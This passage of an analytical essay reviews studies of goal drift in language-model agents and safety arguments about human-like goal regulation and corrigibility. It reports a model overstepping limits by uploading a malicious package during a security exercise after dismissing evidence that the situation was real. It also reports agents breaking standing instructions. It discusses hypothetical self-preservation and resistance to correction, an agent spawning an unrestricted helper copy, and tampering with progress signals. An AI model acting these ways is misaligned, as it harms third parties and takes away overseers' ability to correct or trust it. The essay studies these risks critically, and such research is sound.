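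*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, all five kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure. But when the models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. With extra reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it.

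In another test, the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary emissions goal for 32 steps, and for 10 more after it should have returned to the profit goal. Most put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old ones, although the instructions required them to use the whole budget. A feedback loop that compared the whole portfolio with the profit goal would have kept selling the old stocks until the two matched. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the portfolio back in line with the goal within 10 steps.

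The effect depends on the setting. When Menon and colleagues had models sort patients in a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered from inherited drift, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Newer models can also fail at longer tasks even when no goals conflict. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of computer tasks that took less than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those that took 137 to 163 minutes.

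A model can also have low drift without balancing its goals. In the investment simulation, a perfect model pursues only its assigned objective, and any attention to the other counts as an error. GPT-5.1's results show that it can hold on to an assigned goal, but not whether it could keep BioBlue's two needs near their set points.

### When the priorities change

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle goals that conflict with values they probably acquired in training. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each completed 12 programming requests per run under a standing instruction. In one case, the instruction was to favour speed and skip a security check on payments. The code contained comments in favour of the check, some mild and others written as official warnings.

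GPT-5 mini at first followed an instruction to favour speed over security in all ten runs, but by the ninth request it was breaking the instruction in all of them. It rarely broke the instruction when the priorities were reversed, with the instruction favouring security and the comments favouring speed. When privacy conflicted with the usefulness of data, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry, breaking instructions that favoured usefulness more readily than those that favoured privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite and gave up privacy under pressure.

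The rise over time looks like a neglected goal gaining priority, as in the multiple-goal pursuit model. But the language model also read more arguments for security with every request, so persuasion could also explain the rise. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by holding the comments constant and varying only how many payments had gone unchecked.

It is also debatable whether GPT-5 mini's behaviour was a fault. A human programmer who read several security warnings might also stop following the instruction, or at least ask about it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed criterion for telling acceptable reprioritising from goal drift. It also describes tests in which the user's objective changes during a conversation. Models can have a high overall success rate on these tests but still adapt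 slowly to the change.

An agent can also stick to its task too firmly. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions wrongly said that the models had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, reasoning repeatedly that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not. Copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without having done the preceding work were much more likely to read them as real. Stronger hints barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

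This resembles goal shielding, except that Mythos 5 mentioned the cues in its reasoning and then dismissed them, whereas Goschke and Dreisbach's participants overlooked cues while they concentrated. Simon's interrupt system would not have helped if Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning to decide whether an interruption was justified.

### Do models act on the motivation they report?

Language models can also describe their own motivation. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation to do each of about 1,300 tasks on a scale up to 100. The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two ratings of the same task. They depended heavily on the kind of task, with high ratings for explaining computer code and low ratings for counting to a billion.

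The models then did the tasks, and a language model graded the answers. The models' earlier motivation ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with judged effort, 0.33 with overall performance and 0.18 with answer length. Stated motivation therefore accounts for about a tenth of the variation in judged effort and about 3% of the variation in length. It also predicted which tasks the models chose. When a model was offered the same two tasks twice and picked the same one both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other in separate sessions.

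These links could arise without anything like a motive. A model may give low ratings to tasks it does badly or refuses, such as illegal ones, and then answer them briefly and poorly. The type of task would explain both the rating and the result.

Nahum and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding a sentence before the same task. Sentences that called the task futile or meaningless lowered the ratings and made the answers shorter and worse. But the sentence about futility included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which a model could treat as an instruction. Promising a $1,000 reward raised stated motivation, but its effect on effort varied between models. Threatening to take money away worked better than promising it in four of the five models. Schmidt's participants also gave priority to the college where they could lose a voucher, but a model could have learned this pattern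 from what people have written about losses.

One comparison suggests that the models partly repeat descriptions of people. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 participants how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. For volunteering at an animal shelter, participants expected high motivation from people and low motivation from AI. The models' ratings of their own motivation were also high, although they cannot do the physical work. Across all 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with participants' expectations for people and at 0.39 with their expectations for AI.

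The experiments also don't test the central part of goal regulation. The models gave most of their ratings in separate sessions, so they had no progress to respond to. Nobody told a model halfway through a task that it was ahead or behind and then measured whether it shifted effort to something else, which is what Thürmer, Scheier and Carver did with people.

### Feedback or description

Language models do more than imitate descriptions of goal regulation. In BioBlue's environment with one need, both models adjusted their eating to the variable's distance from its set point, which is a working feedback loop. Newer models can also detect that a temporary goal is complete and return to the main one. The text supplies the discrepancy in the first case and the condition for switching in the second, and the model determines what to do.

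These studies give no good evidence that a language model reliably keeps track of its goals and raises the priority of whichever has fallen behind. The older models stopped balancing their goals even though the environment showed them the numbers, and several newer ones continued a predecessor's mistakes while stating the right goal. Models' ratings of their own motivation are even weaker evidence, because they could come from the type of task and what people have written about it.

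Schmidt's scheduling task would be a better test. An experimenter could give a current model two lines of students, set each line's gap from its goal and the time left, and record which line the model works on. If it favored the line with the larger gap at first and the one with the smaller gap near the deadline, it would show the human pattern. The experimenter could also hide the line lengths and let the model keep its own count, to test whether it can track the gaps itself or only respond to gaps it is given.

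Engineers could try to train models to balance goals unaided, but *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on long tasks can be expensive and can fit a model too closely to its training environment. They could instead have an ordinary program measure how far each goal is from being met and tell the model which one to work on next. The combined system would then adjust its priorities in response to feedback, even if the language model alone does not.

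## Whether human-like goal regulation would make AI safer

An agent can balance its goals and still do harm because one of them is wrong, and the harm can continue if nobody can change that goal. Whether an agent balances its goals, whether those goals are good, and whether it is open to correction are therefore separate questions. Most safety arguments for human-like goal regulation start from balance and draw conclusions about the other two.

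Muraven and Pihlakas both argue that human-like goal regulation would make AI safer. Both respond to a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else to do so. Muraven ran no experiments, and Pihlakas's experiments mainly test whether agents can learn to balance goals. The claim that balanced agents are safer therefore rests largely on reasoning.

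### One bad goal among many

The first of Muraven's arguments has three premises:

1. Designers are likely to specify some goals badly.
2. An agent with a single goal acts on any mistake in that goal without restraint.
3. In an agent with many conflicting goals, each goal has only part of the influence.

Muraven concludes that a mistake in one goal does less damage when the agent has many goals. In his earlier paper, he even expects competing goals to correct such a mistake in the long run.

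The third premise holds only for some ways of combining goals. Suppose a warehouse robot divides a 10-hour day between delivering parcels and checking the aisles for hazards. Its designers value an hour of deliveries at 1.1 and an hour of checks at 1. If the robot adds these values up, every hour it moves from checks to deliveries raises the total by 0.1, so it gets the highest total by doing no checks, even though the two goals have almost equal weight.

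The result changes if each goal's value is concave, meaning that each extra hour adds less than the one before. The table uses square roots for this. The last row instead gives each goal a target of 6 hours and penalises the squared distance from it, with the same weights of 1.1 and 1.

| How the robot combines its goals | Best use of 10 hours | Best use of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 on deliveries, 0 on checks | 20 on deliveries, 0 on checks |
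| Weighted sum of square roots | 5.5 on deliveries, 4.5 on checks | 11 on deliveries, 9 on checks |
| Squared distance from targets | 5 on deliveries, 5 on checks | 6 on deliveries, 6 on checks, 8 idle |

Both alternatives keep the robot from neglecting its checks, but only the targets give it a reason to stop. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) describes a similar shift when two people have opposite preferences about a design. When each person's satisfaction changed at a constant rate, the best compromise was at the edge of the possible range. It moved inside the range when one person's satisfaction rose with diminishing returns and the other's fell at an increasing rate, although each still preferred the same direction as before.

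Muraven's argument is about mistakes, so suppose the designers enter the weight on deliveries as 11 instead of 1.1. In a 10-hour day, the weighted sum still leaves no time for checks. Checks shrink from 4.5 hours to 5 minutes with square roots, but only to 4.2 hours with targets. However, if the designers mistakenly set the delivery target at 60 hours instead of 6, the robot spends all 10 hours on deliveries, because an unreachable goal can take up all the time under squared penalties.

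Dilution also requires the goals to have different faults. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) suggest that using several objectives may protect against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it becomes a target. For this to work, the measures must be somewhat uncorrelated, and no single objective can dominate.

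Suppose each of five goals has a 10% chance of being badly specified. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five goals are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If all five depend on the same faulty camera or misleading training data, that chance could be as high as 10%. Adding goals also raises the chance of at least one mistake, from 10% with one goal to 41% with five if the mistakes are independent. Muraven can reply that a single mistake matters less when four sound goals counteract it, but this again depends on how the agent combines them.

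### Tests of other ways to combine goals

*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) points out that ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for AI differ widely but all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. One way to do this, called maximin, is to judge each action by its result for the goal that would fare worst, and choose the action for which that result is best. This protects every goal but can leave an agent unable to act. If an action has an independent 5% chance of harming each of 50 goals, it has only an 8% chance of harming none of them, so doing nothing will usually look better.

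Smith and colleagues tested softer versions of this rule. One of their functions treats gains and losses differently:

- value = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0
- value = 1 − exp(−x) if x is 0 or below

Here x is the agent's result on one objective, and ln is the natural logarithm. A result of 3 is worth 1.39 and a result of −3 is worth −19.09. The agent therefore puts far more effort into avoiding losses than into making gains, without ignoring gains.

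The tests used small grid worlds in which an agent received one reward for its task and another for avoiding side effects. In one, it had to deliver bottles without leaving broken ones on the floor. Smith and colleagues compared their function with an existing method that prioritizes avoiding side effects up to a fixed threshold. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, but while the agent was still learning to carry bottles, the new function averaged a score of 5.57 compared with 2.55 for the existing method, a difference that would matter for a robot learning with real bottles.

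Squared penalties did less well in a task where the agent had to move a box out of its way. The quick method pushed the box into a corner, where the agent couldn't retrieve it, while the slower method was reversible. An agent with squared penalties for side effects averaged −15.35, and one with the split function averaged 11.06. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the side-effect reward by 10, the agent with squared penalties scored 10.75. Its safety therefore depended on how the designers had scaled the reward. A non-linear formula removes one cause of extreme behaviour, but designers still have to choose the scales well.

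*Projection Optimization* (2025) applies the idea to language models too. It uses a formula to combine several training rewards, and one number in the formula, p, sets how much the result favours fairness among the objectives. When p is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum.

Smith and colleagues propose that an agent ask a person for help when a non-linear rule rejects the action that a weighted sum would have chosen and the agent has no other workable plan. They did not test this, but it is a promising use of goal conflict, because disagreement between the two rules identifies decisions in which a gain on one goal would come with a serious loss on another.

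### Forced switching

Muraven's second argument is that an agent can become obsessed with a goal only if it keeps pursuing it. Muraven concludes that an agent with goal fatigue would not pursue any goal indefinitely, and notes that obsessive pursuit of one goal is rare in people.

The evidence for this kind of fatigue is weak, and even if people have it, interruptions don't necessarily reduce harm. Someone who stops taking heroin just long enough to have dinner is still addicted, and Muraven counts addiction as a failure of self-regulation. Under the earlier rule for fading suppression, faster fading made the student switch more often but didn't change the share of time she gave each goal. A harmful goal would likewise get the same total time, split into shorter periods.

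Some harm also takes very little time. An agent can delete a database in a second, or start a program that keeps running while the agent works on something else.

A defender of switching could reply that an interrupted agent returns to its task with newer information, that it may undo some of the damage while pursuing another goal, and that a person has a chance to step in. This is plausible for slow harms that the agent must carry out itself, such as using up a shared supply, but switching gives little protection against quick or irreversible harms.

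### Starting from human motives

Muraven's third argument is the most ambitious:

1. Evolution and society have shaped the top goals that people share.
2. Most people who have these goals pursue socially approved ends in socially appropriate ways.
3. Designers could give an artificial agent the same top goals.

Muraven concludes that the agent would be aligned with human goals from the start.

An agent can have the same goals as people without wanting people to reach theirs. Two guests who both want the last slice of cake are in conflict because they share a goal. An agent with a human desire for friendship, status and control would want these things for itself.

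Some human motives are also the ones that most worry AI safety researchers. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) lists four drives that could lead almost any sufficiently advanced AI to resist human control: self-preservation, protecting its present goals, acquiring resources and improving its own abilities. Researchers usually expect these drives to arise as means to other goals, but Muraven would build several of them in as goals in their own right. His suggested top goals include survival. The taxonomy he borrows lists gaining control and increasing knowledge and resources under competence, and dominance under relatedness. He also wants the agent's goals to resist change.

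Muraven can answer that people have these motives too and mostly live together peacefully, because morality and concern for others compete with them. He allows designers to make some ethical rules override everything else, but warns that an agent trained too strongly never to hurt anyone might be unable to give an injection. The reply is reasonable, but it makes safety depend on the particular goals and rules that designers choose rather than on how the agent regulates its goals.

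People with sound self-regulation can also do great harm. Muraven acknowledges that a dictator who jails his opponents may convince himself that this is good for society, but thinks self-regulation includes checks on such self-deception. He attributes human misery to failures of self-regulation, not to people's goals.

Neither of his papers examines people who have done great harm. A dictator may plan years ahead, adjust to setbacks, control his temper and stop work to eat with his family. By the measures psychologists use, he may regulate his goals very well, and this would make him more effective. Calling him badly regulated because of what he does to his opponents would make good behaviour part of the definition of good regulation, and the argument would then give designers no reason to expect a feedback system to produce good behaviour.

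People also operate under limits that have little to do with how they manage their goals. Each person has one body and needs sleep, and few can do much damage without other people's help. An AI system may be able to work faster and copy itself. One reader of *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* supported Pihlakas's similar proposal only for agents that have roughly human intelligence and speed and do not copy themselves in large numbers. Muraven's argument from human experience needs the same restriction.

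### Goals that can be satisfied

Pihlakas relies on set points instead of human motives. His argument, in outline, is:

1. A goal with a set point gives an agent a reason to stop, because too much is as bad as too little.
2. When all its goals are near their set points, the agent has little to gain from further action.
3. An agent with little to gain has little reason to take extreme measures or to prevent people from giving it a new task.

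Pihlakas concludes that goals that excess can harm lower the stakes, let the agent rest and make it easier to interrupt. An agent asked for 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stay idle if its other goals were also satisfied. He considers this stricter than "mild optimisation", in which an agent merely tries less hard, because his agent actively avoids excess.

To make the point about lower stakes precise, suppose a robot has two working goals. It can fall at most 10 units short on each, and at every step it loses the square of each shortfall in points. Over 100 steps, it can lose at most 100 × (10² + 10²) = 20,000 points on these goals. If the penalty for injuring someone is more than 20,000 points, no improvement in the robot's work over that period can justify an injury. No finite penalty gives the same protection for an agent that earns a point for every parcel it delivers, with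 no limit on the number.

This works only if all the working goals have limits. Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns for goals without a set point, but these don't create a limit. As the square roots in the warehouse example show, the agent always has a reason to continue. Safety goals need limits too. An agent that aimed for complete certainty that it was safe might use all its resources on checking, and Pihlakas thinks nobody would want to use such an agent.

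### A helper without the limits

In a comment on Pihlakas's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes questioned whether an AI with a limited goal would also limit its effort. He imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also "lazy", in that every thought and action is slightly unpleasant to it. It won't build a fortress around the bin to make the paperclips slightly safer. But it can rent a server and run a copy of itself there with the laziness removed. The copy then works tirelessly to raise the chance that the bin holds exactly 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%, while the original does almost nothing. Byrnes compares this to a person who can't concentrate at a desk job and takes a stimulant.

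He thinks having several goals doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can delegate some of them. For example, an agent that would rather have lunch than build a fortress can have lunch while its helper builds the fortress.

Squared penalties can strengthen his objection. Suppose the agent has its 100 paperclips, but there is a 1% chance that a thief will take them all. Its expected penalty is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the same as for a certain shortfall of 10 paperclips. If a helper could reduce the risk to one in a million, the expected penalty would fall to 0.01. The agent has reached its set point but still has a strong reason to act, because squaring the penalty gives great weight to rare, large losses.

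Pihlakas agreed that an agent might build such a helper and gave several replies:

- He calls homeostasis necessary for safety, but not sufficient.
- Creating a helper is not free, and the main agent remains responsible for what its helper does.
- A properly built helper would have several goals of its own, with diminishing returns on building walls, and would take account of the main agent's other goals.
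- Whoever ordered the paperclips will probably take them away, so the agent has no reason to keep exactly 100 in the bin for ever.

Most of what Byrnes needs for his argument is granted in the first reply. The second and third replies describe how a safe agent should behave, but an agent will behave that way only if its goals give it a reason to. If the fortress blocks a road and none of the agent's goals concerns roads, the damage doesn't count against the helper. Legal responsibility also makes no difference unless the agent cares about the consequences.

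The last reply is stronger because it changes the goal. A designer could ask for 100 paperclips by noon and end the task on delivery, which removes most of the reason to guard them. The designer could also set a target range for the expected number, as in aspiration-based planning. With a 1% risk of theft, the expected number is 99, which is already within a range of 95 to 105, so the agent would have no reason to build a fortress. With either change, an agent could still build a helper for some other purpose, but it would gain less by doing so.

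Byrnes's objection also applies to Muraven's agent. Fatigue and distraction slow its progress towards every goal, so an agent that could change its own program would have a reason to remove them or to create a helper without them.

### Tampering with the progress signal

An agent can appear to make progress by lowering its standards or by altering the progress signal itself, much as people use drugs to change how they feel. Muraven thinks that the feedback system in people is hard to change, and that society disapproves of those who manipulate it for long. An artificial agent would need substitutes for both protections.

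Smith and colleagues discuss one solution, which is to have the agent judge every proposed action by its present objectives. If a robot's objective is to have a charged battery, it should predict that rewriting the battery reading will leave it stranded, and reject the idea. This fails if the objective is to have a high reading, because rewriting the reading would achieve it.

They also suggest that several competing, built-in objectives may make tampering less likely. That could help if each signal has its own sensor and its own protection. If all the signals pass through the same memory, an agent that can rewrite one can rewrite the rest, leaving no intact goal to counter the tampering. If the goals have set points, such an agent might at least stop working instead of pursuing ever higher readings. But an agent that is supposed to watch over a patient is dangerous if it falsely registers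 everything as normal and does nothing.

### Testing an agent whose priorities change

People who rely on an agent need some idea of what it will do. Muraven suggests starting with well-known conflicts such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. But a single result shows only what the agent does given its priorities at that moment. A robot may stop to clear a hazard from an aisle when its battery is full, but go straight to the charger when the battery is almost empty.

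Tests therefore have to vary the agent's internal state as well as its surroundings. Three goals with ten possible levels each give 1,000 internal states to test in every situation. Engineers may also have to repeat the tests for every trained system, as Muraven warned.

An explicit rule for setting priorities would make this easier. If engineers can read the discrepancies and weights, they can calculate in advance when charging will take priority over clearing hazards, which they can't do with an agent that has no such rule. They could also exempt some behaviour from the competition, so that the robot always stops for a person, whatever its battery level. Muraven's agent has less of this advantage because its lower goals and the links between them develop through experience.

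### Correcting a faulty goal

Safe design requires that developers be able to fix mistakes that testing misses, and Muraven's proposal conflicts with this requirement. He expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably make the whole system fail catastrophically, because all its behaviour has developed around the way its goals interact. He considers it a strength of his approach that the system would be "highly resistant to change by either external or internal forces".

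Resistance to changing goals is a strength if the agent's goals are right. A thief couldn't easily give the agent a new purpose, and the agent couldn't easily talk itself out of its values. But this resistance would also prevent developers from repairing a bad goal, and Muraven admits that the system is hard to verify.

An agent may resist a change to its goals by breaking when someone makes the change or by acting to prevent it. Muraven describes the first form of resistance. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the second, noting that a sufficiently capable agent may have a reason to preserve its goals because it can't achieve them if someone replaces them. Muraven's agent could do both, since survival is among its top goals. A developer can switch off an agent that breaks and train a new one, but an agent that acts to prevent changes may be difficult even to switch off.

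Muraven's comparison with people supports the opposite conclusion. In his earlier paper, he writes that the rare person who fails to balance goals will undergo treatment and retraining. So the safety of the human system depends partly on other people being able to intervene, and he would make that difficult in an artificial system.

As a compromise, an agent could accept correction from some people and resist it from others. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which accepts correction from people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. Somebody still has to decide who has that authority when the developer, the company using the agent and the person giving it instructions disagree.

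Pihlakas expects his agents to be easier to correct. They assume their set points may change, so they have little reason to plan far ahead, and once satisfied they gain nothing by preventing a new task. But a satisfied agent may still resist correction, depending on which set point it uses to judge the future. Suppose a robot keeps a room at 20 degrees and learns that the manager is about to ask for 25. If it judges the future by its present set point, it expects a penalty of 25 at every step, the square of the 5-degree error, and has a reason to stop the manager. If it judges the future by whichever set point will apply then, it has no reason to stop the manager, but it may benefit from persuading the manager to choose a set point that is easy to reach.

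Pihlakas wants agents not to resist such changes or cause them, and says the details still need work and testing. He would add goals such as being agreeable and not harming the operators, but let the agent offer a few honest counterarguments. He also suggests people could slow an agent down gradually when it has become too important to switch off.

Potham and Harms go further and make openness to correction the agent's only top goal, so it would have no incentive to protect any other objective. This brings back the single goal that Muraven wanted to avoid and the risk that designers specify it badly. Potham and Harms hope that an agent that is nearly right would help people find and correct its remaining faults. They present this as a hypothesis and propose experiments to test it.

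An example from Potham and Harms separates having good goals, balancing goals well, and being open to correction. A person tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired tins to a food bank instead. Many people would approve of the agent's goals, and it has found a good balance between obeying and avoiding waste. But Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the agent put its own aim ahead of the instruction. They also count an agent's refusal to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust as a failure. Openness to correction can therefore conflict with good goals, and they want technical limits that block certain harmful actions regardless of who gives the order.

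Self-regulation theory is most useful for balancing goals, because it provides formulas for deciding which goal should come first and when that should change. It also describes what people want and how lower goals follow from higher ones, but designers can't use it to decide what an AI should want. On correction, it explains how people revise their own goals after success and failure, which is different from letting someone else revise them.

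The feedback loop suggests that a lasting correction has to reach the top goals, which are the ones Muraven most wants to protect from change. A thermostat compensates for an open window but follows its dial, and in a hierarchy each goal sets the dial for the goal below it. If a manager lowers a robot's daily target from 50 parcels to 30, the robot may soon raise it again to meet a higher goal of keeping customers supplied.
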